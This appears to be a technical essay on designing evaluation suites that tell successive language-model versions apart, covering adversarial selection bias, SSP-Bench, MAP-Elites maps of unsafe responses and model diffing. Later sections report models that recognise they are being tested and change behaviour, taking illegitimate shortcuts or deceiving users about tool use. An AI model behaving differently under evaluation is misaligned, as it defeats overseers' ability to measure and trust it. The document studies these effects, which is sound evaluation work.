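A performance gap between models A and B can be perfectly repeatable and still be specific to those two models. Suppose A, B and C each always fail their own random 5% of word problems and always solve the rest, so all three are equally good. A search for problems that A solves and B fails will fill its archive with problems from B's 5%.

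| Version | Random problems | Archive of A's wins over B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 100% |
| B | 95% | 0% |
| C | 95% | 95% |

Fresh runs would confirm every gap between A and B. But C also scores 95 points higher than B on this archive, as would any other model whose failures are unrelated to B's. Adding an equal number of B's wins over A doesn't fix this, because A and B would then each score 50% and C would still score 95%. Real models share many weaknesses, so the effect is usually smaller. A suite meant to work on later versions has to expose those shared weaknesses.

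Mutation can also create peculiar cases. Dubrovsky and Gureeva (2025), in *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks*, edited MMLU questions without changing their meaning. The edits lowered one model's score while largely sparing others, which changed the models' ranking. They did this on purpose, but a search that rewrites problems and rewards the gap between A and B can easily do the same unintentionally.

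### What happens to the model in the loop

In the classic study of this effect, *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) made four datasets of language and common-sense questions harder with a filter called AFLite. The filter trains many simple classifiers on one model's internal representations of the questions, then removes the questions that these classifiers usually get right. Phang and colleagues ran the filter with each of 18 models in turn and tested all 18 on the remaining questions.

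On MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with one of the strongest models, none scored above 45%, where guessing would give about 33%. The scores were then so close that a few questions could change the ranking, and it did vary with the choice of filter. Filtering also put the model used as the filter at a disadvantage. Except for the weakest models, which had no room to fall, models typically dropped several places when tested on questions filtered with their own base model, and none rose.

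Stronger filters also left more questions on which human annotators had disagreed about the answer, so the comparison increasingly depended on disputable cases.

The same study found signs of the effect in questions that people write to fool a particular model. In the second and third rounds of the ANLI dataset, writers targeted RoBERTa-Large, which scored markedly below chance, while most other models scored at about chance. The study had too few datasets of this kind to draw a firm conclusion. Phang and colleagues recommend testing a wide range of models and not using the targeted model to measure how hard the dataset is.

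A model that writes the questions can gain an advantage. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025), which measured this mainly in machine translation, reports that each model ranked itself first relative to the consensus of its peers. *Silencer* (2025) also found this self-bias, and that some models score too low on model-written benchmarks in general. Li and colleagues warn that GPT-4's questions may favour other OpenAI models. So A and B should be kept out of the writing as well as the checking.

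Comparing a model used in the search with closely related models that the search did not use can reveal such a bias. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese medical safety test, kept only harmful questions that at least two of five model families had refused. Claude Sonnet 4 was the only model version used in both the filter and the final test, so a biased filter should have raised its score above those of other Claude models. Comparing whole families is less informative because the families in the filter included strong Claude and GPT models.

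### Selected questions against random ones

Research on shortening benchmarks provides larger tests, because it selects questions using some models and checks the selection on others. In *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) kept the tenth of each benchmark that was most informative about the total scores of 30 models, then used those questions to predict the scores of other models. They compared the predicted and true rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that the two rankings place in the same order minus the share they place in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones.

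| Models tested | Selected questions | Random questions |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to those used for selection | 0.835 | 0.770 |
| A family absent from the selection | 0.798 | 0.741 |
| The top 30%, with selection on the bottom half | 0.511 | 0.758 |

(The middle row omits one of the seven benchmarks.)

The selected questions worked well on a new family of models but much worse than random ones on stronger models. They were of medium difficulty for the weaker models, so strong models may pass nearly all of them. The random questions barely got worse, so the fact that strong models score closer together can't explain much of the drop. Some of the drop may come from the formula that turns answers into predicted scores. Another selection method, which just takes a weighted average of the answers, fell only from 0.744 to 0.687.

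A new version usually belongs to a familiar family but is stronger than the models before it. One release rarely improves enough to move from the bottom half to the top 30%, but several releases together might.

*DISCO* (Rubinstein, Raible et al., 2025) reports more encouraging results from splitting models by date. The researchers picked the 100 MMLU questions on which 382 older models disagreed most, and used them to rank about 40 models published later. The Spearman rank correlation with the full benchmark was 0.987, compared with 0.933 for 100 random questions with the same prediction method. Spearman correlations tend to be higher than Kendall correlations. Splitting the models at random gave 0.986, so the later models were probably not very different from the earlier ones.

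The number of models used for selection mattered far more. The correlation was still 0.969 with 100 models, but it fell to 0.844 with 30, 0.787 with ten and 0.652 with three. The predictor was also trained on those models, so better selection isn't the whole explanation. Still, a search guided only by A and B uses two models, fewer than any of these settings. Similarly, in *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026), the proposed method of choosing among random subsets had its greatest advantage when only a few models' results were available, and it remained comparable to the best alternatives with hundreds or thousands of models.

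A held-out test can also be too easy. Qian and colleagues checked their shortened benchmarks on three models not used in the selection, and these moved by an average of only one place in a ranking of 14. But all three came from the Qwen2.5 family, and other models from that family had been used in the selection. Their scores on the full benchmarks were also so far apart, at 47%, 31% and 4%, that almost any set of questions would put them in the right order.

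### SSP-Bench and its three panels

*SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) uses separate sets of models to guide the search and to test its result. The system generates prompts that test whether a model refuses harmful requests (safety), avoids false answers to factual questions (hallucination), helps with harmless requests that sound risky (over-refusal) and withholds personal details contained in a document (privacy).

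- The steering panel consists of three open models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, one each from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Their results after each round tell the generator whether to write harder or easier prompts.
- The evaluation panel consists of other models from the same families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. Their results decide which candidates enter the final suite.
- The testing panel has 24 models, including GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and newer Qwen and Gemma models. It serves only to produce the final rankings.

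The prompts and their labels are based on facts from Wikipedia and records of real AI incidents. The privacy test fills fixed templates with invented personal details instead of using the steering.

The selection maximises a weighted sum of four quantities. Difficulty is the share of the evaluation panel that fails a prompt. Separability, which has the largest weight, is the variance across the panel. Novelty is the prompt's distance from an existing benchmark in an embedding, and diversity is its distance from the other selected prompts. For safety, this method selected 1,768 of 4,656 candidates. The diversity term discourages near-copies, but without a MAP-Elites grid, nothing reserves a place for the best prompt of each kind or shows which kinds are missing.

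Deniz's group judged the resulting suites with three numbers:

- stability = (1 + τ) / 2, where τ is the average correlation between the rankings from three runs of the whole procedure
- discrimination = the share of model pairs whose scores differ by more than one percentage point
- Q = 2 × stability × discrimination / (stability + discrimination)

Apart from ties, stability is the share of model pairs that two runs put in the same order. Q is the harmonic mean of stability and discrimination, which stays close to the lower of the two. For example, if stability is 1 and discrimination is 0.2, the ordinary mean is 0.6 but Q is 0.33.

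| Test | Stability | Discrimination | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 0.966 | 0.942 | 0.954 |
| Hallucination | 0.868 | 0.859 | 0.863 |
| Over-refusal | 0.927 | 0.874 | 0.900 |
| Privacy | 0.978 | 0.963 | 0.971 |

These are good results on models that had no influence on the suite, but a suite that ranked models at random could still reach a Q of 0.67, because two unrelated rankings have a stability of 0.5. One percentage point is also a low threshold. If two models have safety rates near 70% and their results are independent, the standard error of the difference over 1,768 prompts is about 1.5 points. The three runs weren't completely separate either, since later ones took account of the output of earlier ones, and the privacy runs changed only the details filled into the templates.

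Deniz and colleagues also made a more informative comparison, with 20 random subsets of the same size from the candidate pool. On safety, the random subsets had an average Q of 0.896, against 0.954 for the selected prompts, and discrimination of 0.852, against 0.942. On hallucination, Q was 0.835 for the random subsets and 0.863 for the selected prompts. Selection therefore helped on models the search had not used, but random subsets of a well-made pool already had most of the quality.

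They also repeated the safety search with GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash as the steering panel. These models refused 76.8% of the prompts, compared with 58.6% for the small open models, but the two suites produced almost identical rankings of the testing panel (τ = 0.928). For hallucination, the agreement was 0.969 and hardly changed without the three new steering models in the ranking, although Phang's results might suggest a clear penalty for them. Steering selects more gently than AFLite because it mainly removes prompts that are trivially easy or too hard for all models. Both versions also used the same evaluation panel for the final selection.

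### What the new rankings revealed

The new safety ranking was almost uncorrelated with the ranking from aiXamine, an existing benchmark (τ = −0.016). aiXamine's safety score averages nine tests, seven of which check whether a model refuses harmful requests and two of which check whether its output contains harmful language. Using only the seven refusal tests raised τ to 0.670. A low correlation between a new suite and an older benchmark's overall score is therefore poor evidence that the new suite has found hidden weaknesses, unless both measure the same thing.

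The near-zero correlation also depends on which models were in the panel. Across ten models that HELM Safety, another benchmark, also covers, the correlation with the same nine-test average was 0.467. None of the ten is from the Qwen 3.5 family. That family's five models were the bottom five of 24 on the old score but ranked between third and sixth on the new one. Models from the same family behave alike, so these five provide less evidence than five independent models would.

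On the old benchmark, the smallest Gemma-3 model was 1.1 points safer than the largest (93.3% against 92.2%), but on the new prompts it was 8.3 points safer (93.8% against 85.5%). The largest model often gave a warning and then complied. This is plausibly a regression that the old, almost saturated benchmark had hidden, but its size is uncertain because the paper's comparison of two judges lists 13.5% for the largest model instead of 85.5%. That comparison also gives different safety rates for several other models.

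The testing panel also includes two pairs of successive versions: Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Haiku 4.5, and Grok 4 Fast and Grok 4.1 Fast. The table gives the newer version's score minus the older one's, in percentage points, calculated from the published results.

| Test | Claude, old benchmark | Claude, new suite | Grok, old benchmark | Grok, new suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | −2.4 | −6.1 | −9.0 | +0.2 |
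| Hallucination | +5.9 | +0.9 | +0.1 | −1.4 |
| Over-refusal | +15.1 | +29.0 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| Privacy | −2.1 | +1.9 | −0.2 | −5.3 |

The new suite widened some gaps between models and narrowed others. The Grok versions scored only 0.2 points apart on safety, even though the suite separated 94% of all model pairs by more than a point. A suite that ranks a varied panel of models well can evidently be of little use for assessing a small update.

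Breaking a total down by type of prompt can reveal some of the difference between models that the total hides. The two Claude versions withheld the personal details on 52.0% and 53.9% of the privacy prompts. The newer version leaked details less often than the older one when asked to paraphrase a document (56.1% against 82.4%), but more often when asked for the details indirectly (66.6% against 36.4%). The search used neither model to select the suite, so it can't have produced these opposite differences. They depend somewhat on the scoring rule, which looks for exact matches and misses a leaked phone number if the model adds dashes. A judge model that counts such leaks lowered the newer version's overall score to 44.4% and left the older one's at 52.1%.

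*SSP-Bench* is good evidence that a suite built with smaller and mostly older open models can separate newer ones. It doesn't test a search guided by one pair of versions and then applied to the next pair.

### A protocol for successive versions

Suppose a developer has six versions of a model, numbered 1 to 6.

1. Search on older pairs, such as 1 with 2 and 3 with 4. No version should appear twice. If the pairs were 1 with 2 and 2 with 3, a problem that only version 2 fails would separate both, and the archive would fill up with version 2's peculiarities.
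2. Freeze the suite. This covers the problems, the answer keys, the grader and the number of runs, along with a list of the cells where the search found gaps. Afterwards, remove a problem only if a reviewer who doesn't know which version failed it finds a fault.
3. Have versions 5 and 6 answer every problem.
4. Build a random suite of equal size, with one valid problem for each filled cell, and give it to versions 5 and 6 under the same conditions.
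5. Repeat the search from new seeds and starting problems, at least twice, and test those suites on versions 5 and 6 too.

A developer who has only models A, B and C can't do this. B's failures shaped the suite, so C scoring higher than B on it is weak evidence of progress. A trial of the method could get the missing pairs from open model families with a long series of releases.

The average absolute gap between two versions' success rates would be a misleading way to compare the searched suite with the random one, because chance inflates it most on problems of medium difficulty, and the searched suite may contain more of those. It is better to split each problem's runs into two halves, measure the gap in each half, and multiply the two gaps. If version 5 leads by 0.4 in one half and 0.2 in the other, the product is 0.08. The expected product is the square of the true gap, so it is zero when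 the two versions have the same success rate. With 379 problems per suite and 20 runs per problem for each of the two versions, comparing one searched suite with one random suite takes 30,320 responses.

Suppose the products average 0.04 on the searched suite and 0.01 on the random one, which correspond to typical gaps of 0.2 and 0.1. Then the search has found weaknesses that carry over to a new pair. If both averages are 0.01, it has not found such weaknesses, however large the gaps were between the versions that guided it. The result from a single new pair can still be misleading. If the searched suite had an even chance of beating the random one on each new pair, it would win on three in a row one time in eight.

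Repeated searches will rarely return the same problems, so the archives should be compared by cell, to see whether they show gaps between versions 5 and 6 in the same cells and in the same direction. If the versions didn't differ, three archives would still agree on the direction in about a quarter of the cells by chance, or roughly 95 of 379, leaving ties aside. Agreement in 200 cells would be a much stronger result.

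It also makes sense to spend part of the budget on a small new search with versions 5 and 6. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicted the benchmark scores of each of 27 models using only earlier models and one, five or ten of the model's own scores. Those few scores contributed more to the predictions than additional older models did. The new search should stay separate from the frozen suite, and its results can guide the suite for versions 7 and 8.

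### How a suite ages

A suite stops separating models when every version solves its problems. Deniz and colleagues report that average safety scores have reached at least 99% on one established framework and 97.5% on another. When two versions both solve a problem almost every time, any gap between them is too small to measure with a practical number of runs.

The suite should still keep some solved problems, because a regression is often a failure on something that earlier versions could do. Each of these problems needs fewer runs, because if a new version fails one half the time, a failure will appear within a few attempts.

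Problems can also end up in training data. If both versions have learned the answers, the gap between them disappears. If only the newer one was trained after the suite became public, it gets a lead that doesn't reflect better ability.

For the word problems, this is fairly easy to check, because the program can generate a sibling for each problem, with the same chain of operations but different numbers and a different story. Suppose version B gets 80% on both the published problems and their siblings, while version C gets 95% on the published problems and 80% on the siblings. B's equal scores indicate that the siblings are no harder, so C has probably memorised the published answers. The check should use the random suite, because if the search chose an elite because B failed it, B will tend to score higher on the elite's siblings, whether or not anyone has trained on the elite itself.

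### Tasks that change with the models

*Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (Dai, Meinardus and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which an archive of tasks and an archive of models develop together. It makes new models by merging the weights of existing ones and adding small random changes. Every few generations, a large language model writes new tasks, each with an answer and a program that scores responses.

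The share of current models that pass a task determines whether the writer makes an easier version, a harder version or a new variant. A judge model compares the result with the three most similar tasks ever accepted and rejects it if it adds too little. The writer then tries to solve its own task and repairs errors in the scoring program. If no model can solve the finished task, the system discards it and restores its parent.

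This last rule removes many faulty tasks, but it also removes valid ones that only the next version will solve. The suite's maintainers could set the removed tasks aside and retry them after each release.

The reported gains are in model performance. A group of eight models evolved from Qwen2.5 7B solved 9.78% more benchmark questions than a model with 72 billion parameters, but the larger model gave one answer per question, while the group gave eight and needed only one to be right. Compared with eight answers from the ordinary 7B model, the gain was 0.61%, and the average over four base models was 2.04%. Performance on outside benchmarks improved over the generations, so the changing tasks remained useful for choosing models. That is encouraging for renewing a test suite, but it doesn't establish that the new tasks separate two similar models better than the tasks they replaced.

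Dai and colleagues also had to keep models comparable, so whenever the tasks change, their system retests the stored models on the new ones. It also keeps a permanent archive of all accepted tasks and uses that archive, rather than the latest batch, to choose the final group of models.

### Linking an old suite to a new one

Suppose B scored 72% on the old word-problem suite, and C scores 66% on its replacement. C may be worse, or the new problems may be harder. If B is still available, the simplest solution is to run it on the whole new suite. If the provider has withdrawn B, we can compare the two scores only through problems that appear in both suites.

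Suppose the suites share 100 problems, and with one answer per problem, B solved 70 of them and C solved 78. C then leads by eight points on the same material, and the new suite is probably harder. If C's lead is the same on the rest of the new suite, B would have scored about 58% there. This comparison is rough because 14 problems were solved only by C and 6 only by B, which gives the lead a standard error of about 4 points. Several hundred shared problems, or more runs on each, would make it more reliable.

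The shared problems should be a random sample from every part of the grid. If they were elites that the search had kept because B failed them, C would get an advantage unrelated to progress. The shared problems should also stay private, because if C has seen one in training, C will look better than it is and the new suite will look harder than it is.

Statistical models can rank systems that answered different questions from a common pool. ONEBench, for example, counts each question as a vote for every model that got it right over every model that got it wrong, and reportedly still works when 95% of the results are missing. Bowyer and colleagues found no benefit when every model had answered the same questions (τ was 0.806 with this method and 0.825 with plain averages). The method becomes useful after several renewals, when A and D no longer share any problems and are connected only through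 B and C. Each link adds error, so a small set of problems kept in every edition gives a more direct comparison.

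## Reading the map when comparing two versions

To compare versions A and B, a developer can run a separate search against each and compare the two maps, or test both versions on the same cases. Separate searches fill the maps with different cases, so a difference between the maps can come from the searches rather than the models.

### A separate archive for each model

*Manifold of Failure* (Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) mapped unsafe responses by running MAP-Elites on one model at a time, for 15,000 iterations per model, on a 25 × 25 grid whose axes describe the wording of a prompt. Judge models rated each response from 0 to 1 for ten kinds of harm, and the highest rating became the prompt's score.

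| | Llama-3-8B | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 63% | 36% | 72% |
| Cells with a score above 0.5 | 370 | 146 | 0 |
| Mean score of the filled cells | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.47 |
| QD-score | 366.9 | 165.8 | 213.2 |

Munshi and colleagues write that GPT-5 mini has the lowest QD-score, but their table shows that GPT-OSS-20B does, and multiplying the number of filled cells by the mean score confirms this. Ranking the models' safety by QD-score would be badly misleading. The search found 146 cells with a score above 0.5 for GPT-OSS-20B and none for GPT-5 mini, which has the higher QD-score only because its map has twice as many filled cells.

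The same researchers mapped five more models, including two successive versions of Claude Haiku (3.5 and 4.5), with a smaller budget of 3,000 queries, running each search three times. The newer version averaged 95 cells above 0.5 and the older one 71, but this gap is weak evidence of a regression. The older version's count had a standard deviation of 37 cells between runs, so its three-run average has a standard error of about 21, almost as large as the gap of 24. Much of the gap also comes from coverage, because the search filled more cells for the newer version. About 65% of the filled cells were above 0.5 for the newer version and 61% for the older one.

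The overlap between the maps is just as hard to interpret. Of all the cells in either Haiku archive, half were in both. For Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which come from different companies, the figure was 69%. It would be odd if two versions of Haiku really had less in common than those two models. Judging this would require the overlap between two archives of the same model, which Munshi and colleagues don't report.

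Separate searches can make two identical versions look different by chance. Suppose A and B are identical, and in each of 400 cells both always fail on the same 1 in 30 word problems. If each search tests its own 25 random problems per cell, it finds a failure in about 57% of the cells. In about 196 cells, only one of the two searches finds a failure. About half of these would look like regressions and the rest like repairs. If both versions had answered the same 25 problems, they would have failed on exactly the same ones. Real searches can differ even more, because each builds new cases from the failures it has already found.

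Separate archives still show how badly each model can fail when a search is tailored to it, which a suite built on older models may underestimate. A developer who already has two archives can make them comparable by having both versions answer both sets of cases on fresh runs. Suppose B fails 70% of the cases found against A, while A fails only 30% of the cases found against B. Then most of the weaknesses found in A remain in B, and most of those found in B are new. If the versions were identical and the searches had equal budgets, the two figures should be about the same.

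### What an empty cell can mean

In the search by Munshi and colleagues, a prompt could enter an empty cell only if it scored at least 0.05. A cell could therefore stay empty because the search never produced a prompt for it, or because the model responded safely to every prompt there. These cases look the same on the map, although only the second is good news about the model.

GPT-OSS-20B's map probably contains both kinds of empty cell. PAIR, another search method with the same budget, filled 395 cells for this model, while MAP-Elites filled 227, so at least 168 of the cells that MAP-Elites left empty could be filled. Only 73 of PAIR's cells scored above 0.5, half as many as MAP-Elites found. But random prompts filled 33 cells for Llama-3-8B and only five for GPT-OSS-20B. A prompt's place on the grid doesn't depend on which model responds to it, so the most likely explanation is that GPT-OSS-20B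 responded safely to many of the random prompts.

*Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (Shihab and Afrin, 2026) avoids this confusion by counting visited cells separately from cells with a confirmed failure. Shihab and Afrin tested models that score the steps of a solution, searching for edits that make a correct solution wrong but raise its score. They point out that even a filled cell gives only a lower bound, because the search may have missed the worst case in it.

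They also show that high coverage limits how many bad cells can remain, but not how severe the worst one is. In a simulation with 576 cells of known severity, they treated every cell the search had reached as repaired and looked at the worst one left. With 55% of the cells covered, its severity was 0.95 on a scale where the original worst cell was 1. It was still 0.95 at 82% coverage, and 0.62 at 96%.

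A map of the word problems should therefore use different colours for cells that are impossible to fill, cells that the search never reached, and cells where it tested problems and found no gap. If 25 random problems from a cell show no gap, up to 11% of the cell's problems could still separate A from B, at the 95% confidence level. If 100 show no gap, the limit falls to 3%. Both figures hold only if each problem is run enough times to reveal any gap that exists.

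### The map's average and the average in use

Suppose versions A and B have answered the same cases and the developer wants to know which is better overall. An average over the grid counts every cell equally, although most user requests may fall in a few cells. In the example below, B gains ten percentage points in 60% of the cells and loses five in the rest.

| Cells | Share of cells | Share of use | B's change | Effect on the map's mean | Effect on the use-weighted mean |
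|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B gains | 60% | 10% | +10 | +6.0 | +1.0 |
| B loses | 40% | 90% | −5 | −2.0 | −4.5 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | | +4.0 | −3.5 |

The average user would be worse off with B, even though B has the higher mean across the map. B is better only for users with more than a third of their requests in the first group of cells. Each user can check this by weighting the map's cells to match their own requests.

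The map's mean also depends on the bin edges. If the suite builder split each cell in the first group in two, that group would make up 75% of the grid and the mean would rise to 6.25, even though neither model had changed.

To estimate the weights, a developer can sort a random sample of real requests into the grid. A thousand requests would put only two or three in the average cell of a 20 × 20 grid, so it is better to assign weights to larger blocks of cells. The developer should also count the requests that don't belong anywhere on the grid. If 40% of the sample aren't word problems, even a perfect map describes only 60% of use.

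### Fresh cases within each cell

Weighting doesn't correct the gaps themselves, because an elite describes one unusual problem rather than its cell, even if its gap holds up on fresh runs. To estimate the average effect of replacing A with B, the developer should draw new problems at random from each cell, without selecting them by score, and have both versions answer them. The estimate is

average change = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₜdₜ

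where w is a cell's share of use and d is B's share of right answers minus A's on the fresh problems from that cell. Its standard error is the square root of the sum of w²s²/n over all cells, where s is the standard deviation of the difference on a single problem and n is the number of fresh problems in the cell.

If the versions disagree on about a quarter of the problems, s in the formula is about 0.5. With 400 fresh problems, the standard error is then 3.6 points if they are spread evenly over the cells in the table above, and 2.5 points if they are spread in proportion to use. With 1,600 problems spread in proportion to use, it falls to 1.25 points, which gives an 80% chance of detecting the loss of 3.5 points. That takes 3,200 responses, or 4% of the 80,000 needed for a search with five runs per version. A search is worth running to find the kinds of problem on which B is worse, but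 a developer who only wants to know which version is better on average doesn't need one.

Generated problems may differ from the ones users write, even within the same cell, so real requests are preferable where they exist. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used real requests to test OpenAI's models in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They sampled conversations with an earlier model, cut each off after a user's message, and had the next model write the reply. They used the replies to predict how often the next model would misbehave after release, for example by deceiving users about its use of tools.

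The best evidence that a collection of hard cases is a poor guide to average change comes from comparing ordinary conversations with OpenAI's set of real prompts that previously led its models to misbehave. Among kinds of misbehaviour whose actual rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the ordinary conversations predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, while the selected prompts did so in seven, about what guessing would achieve. An archive of elites is also a selected set, so its average may do no better.

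Predictions from ordinary conversations can also be far off. For one fault in GPT-5.4, the predicted rate was 1.7 per 100,000 replies and the actual rate was 35.2, apparently because the simulation did not match the real environment closely enough. Separately, a failure that happens once in ten million conversations probably won't appear in a sample of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for the oversampling afterwards. An archive could show which kinds of conversation to sample.

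Suppose an archive flags a group of cells that receives 1% of use, and B fails 5% of fresh cases there. A random sample of 1,000 requests would probably contain none of these failures. A sample of 1,000 from those cells would contain about 50, so the developer could estimate that the cells add 0.05 percentage points to B's overall failure rate. The overall rate would still be uncertain, because even if B passed 1,000 cases from the rest of the grid, its failure rate there could be as high as 0.3%.

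### What to publish with the map

The next table shows one way to present a comparison of A and B, using invented numbers. The developer has grouped the cells into four blocks and drawn 100 fresh problems from each, and each version has answered every problem once. The last two columns give each version's largest lead in the archive that a retest confirmed.

| Steps | Share of use | Only A right | Only B right | B minus A, in points (95% interval) | A's largest lead | B's largest lead |
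|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 70% | 3 | 9 | +6 (−1 to +13) | none | 0.3 |
| 6–10 | 20% | 18 | 6 | −12 (−21 to −3) | 0.6 | none |
| 11–15 | 8% | 15 | 15 | 0 (−11 to +11) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 16–20 | 2% | – | – | no valid problems found | – | – |

Weighted by use, B is 1.8 points ahead, but the 95% interval runs from about −3 to +7. The empty block receives only 2% of use, so it can move the average by at most two points in either direction. The average therefore doesn't show which version is better, but the second row shows a loss that the developer should look into. In the third row, the difference is 0 even though the versions disagree 30 times, and the archive contains confirmed leads for each version over the other.

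Sheng and Lu measure the harm to existing users with the negative flip rate, the share of the old version's right answers that the new version gets wrong. If A solved 72 of the problems in the second row, the rate is 18 out of 72, or 25%. Some of these flips would also appear between two runs of A on the same problems, so anyone publishing the rate should also give the rate between two runs of A.

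*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) builds such a null test into every comparison. When the method finds no change, it also gives the largest change it could have missed. Kaplan tested it on models he had altered by training them on harmful medical advice. The models became more inclined to seek resources for themselves and to comply with harmful requests. A single score over all the questions would not have shown this, because the change was concentrated in a few areas.

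One of the altered models, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason before it answers. With reasoning off, its answers got steadily worse as the harmful share of its training data grew. With reasoning on, Kaplan could not distinguish its answers from those of a model trained on correct advice until that share passed three quarters. The test description should therefore include the reasoning setting, and a developer who plans to offer B with reasoning both on and off needs a map for each setting.

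The description should also name the search panel, the held-out panel and any judge model, and give the number of candidates tried in each cell. A cell with more candidates tends to have an elite with a larger gap. If the true gaps in a cell follow a normal distribution, the largest of five lies about 1.2 standard deviations above the average, and the largest of 100 about 2.5. Two cells where A and B differ equally can therefore look very different on the map if most of the search's candidates fell in one of them.

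Claims about whole regions need their own test. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes finding an example of a behaviour from establishing a pattern. The researchers had language models look for patterns in the behaviour of other models, and without statistical control, 40% to 95% of the reported patterns were false. Reserving half of the queries for a retest reduced the false share to about their 10% target, but an average of 36% of the true discoveries were also lost. Their procedure remains valid when the findings depend on one another, as they will when neighbouring cells hold rewrites of the same problem.

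### Cases that look like tests

A generated word problem padded with irrelevant sentences doesn't look much like a request from a real user. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts as tests or real use, it labelled 99% to 100% of the transcripts from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5% of real conversations. In 27% of tests for scheming (when a model secretly pursues its own goals), GPT-5.2 reasoned explicitly, without being asked, that it was being evaluated, compared with 0.02% of real conversations. A suite builder can search a model's reasoning for such remarks but shouldn't count on finding them. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, based on the institute's pre-release tests of models.

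A model's recognition that it is being tested matters for the map only if it changes what the model does. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) reports that six models handled warnings and restrictions less well in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured changed the results substantially. A false description moved them in the opposite direction from a true one. If an odd-looking case leads A and B to different guesses about its purpose, they may respond differently to it and still behave alike in ordinary use.

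Two versions can also react differently to the same hint. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task, saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, and measured how often two versions of Claude Fable took an illegitimate shortcut.

| | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the line | 57% | 34% | 23 points |
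| With the line | 53% | 7% | 46 points |

A one-sentence hint doubled the gap between the versions. This result is tentative and from a single environment, but it shows how a suite could exaggerate an improvement. A search that rewards large gaps would make this worse, because it would favour cases with such hints even if nobody asked for them.

The effect doesn't always appear. Kaplan found that the questions that looked most like tests revealed at least as much change as the others. The effect is probably small for arithmetic. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 reasoned about how it was being overseen in 62% to 76% of alignment tests but in only 1.5% of its answers to AIME, a mathematics competition. A suite that tests honesty or obedience to rules is at much greater risk.

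A suite builder can check whether the appearance of a test contributes to the difference between A and B by rewriting 50 elites twice, keeping the calculation each time. One rewrite is an ordinary request, such as a customer's question about an invoice, and the other is a new exam question. The exam rewrite is needed for comparison because the search chose the originals for their large gaps, so the gaps will probably shrink somewhat whatever the new wording. If the gaps are clearly smaller in the ordinary requests than in the new exam questions, the appearance of a test was part of the difference.

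### Other ways to find what changed

No published study appears to have run the whole procedure, from choosing the axes to testing on unused models, on successive versions of one language model. Munshi and colleagues recommend maps like theirs for comparing one version with the next, but they didn't try it. Several other methods compare versions, and they find different things.

*Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) reports a regression that makes a good test. Claude Haiku 3 preserved all the doctests in Python code, which are small usage examples that also serve as tests. Haiku 3.5 removed every one, and Haiku 4.5 preserved them all again. A grid of arithmetic problems could not reveal this, and neither could a coding benchmark that only checks whether the program runs.

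Model diffing could do this if the prompts included such code. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) gave two models the same 1,000 prompts from real conversations. A language model described the differences between each pair of responses. A program then grouped similar descriptions and turned each group into a hypothesis, which the researchers checked on 500 other prompts. Using this method on two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, they found that the newer one used more tables. A direct count confirmed this, with tables in 13.9% of the newer version's responses and 0.7% of the older version's.

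This result is easier to act on than a coloured cell, and nobody had to think of tables in advance. But the method finds only what the sampled prompts bring out. Kempf and colleagues also tried it on a model trained to assume that its user is a woman, and the method missed this assumption because the responses rarely expressed it. A search that writes its own test cases can deliberately look for rare behaviour.

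*BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) looks for kinds of text that one model predicts better than another, and finds some as specific as the word "were" in phrases like "if you were". These findings are useful for understanding a language model in detail, but they are very different from wrong answers that a user would notice. Researchers with access to the models' internals can also compare their representations directly, and *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) extends this to models with different architectures. This method might catch a tendency like the hidden assumption about gender, but outsiders can't use it on models whose weights are secret.

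Fixed tests are the cheapest option. Parikh (2026), in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, gives identical public prompts to each new model for a few dollars or less. Adding "right?" to the end of a claim changed how often models endorsed it by up to 32 points. It tended to make earlier generations agree more and later ones less. *Alteron* (2026) tests text classifiers in a similar way, using a frozen test set and reworded copies of its inputs. In a pilot, a new version could be better overall and still fail more often on the reworded copies. Such tests work well for tracking a known behaviour over many releases, but they would have caught Haiku's missing doctests only if someone had thought to test for them.

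Regression fuzzing, which generates inputs on which two versions of a model disagree, is the method most similar to the search for separating cases. *One Verdict Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that regression fuzzing compares only one verdict per input. It proposes running each test under several configurations and flagging tests that pass under fewer configurations than before. Fuzzing could supply candidates for an archive, but without a grid it doesn't show which kinds of input the search has neglected.

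A developer could use model diffing to choose the axes and MAP-Elites to explore them. If diffing on real coding requests showed that Haiku 3.5 drops doctests, a grid with programming language on one axis and number of embedded tests on the other could show whether the model drops embedded tests only in Python.
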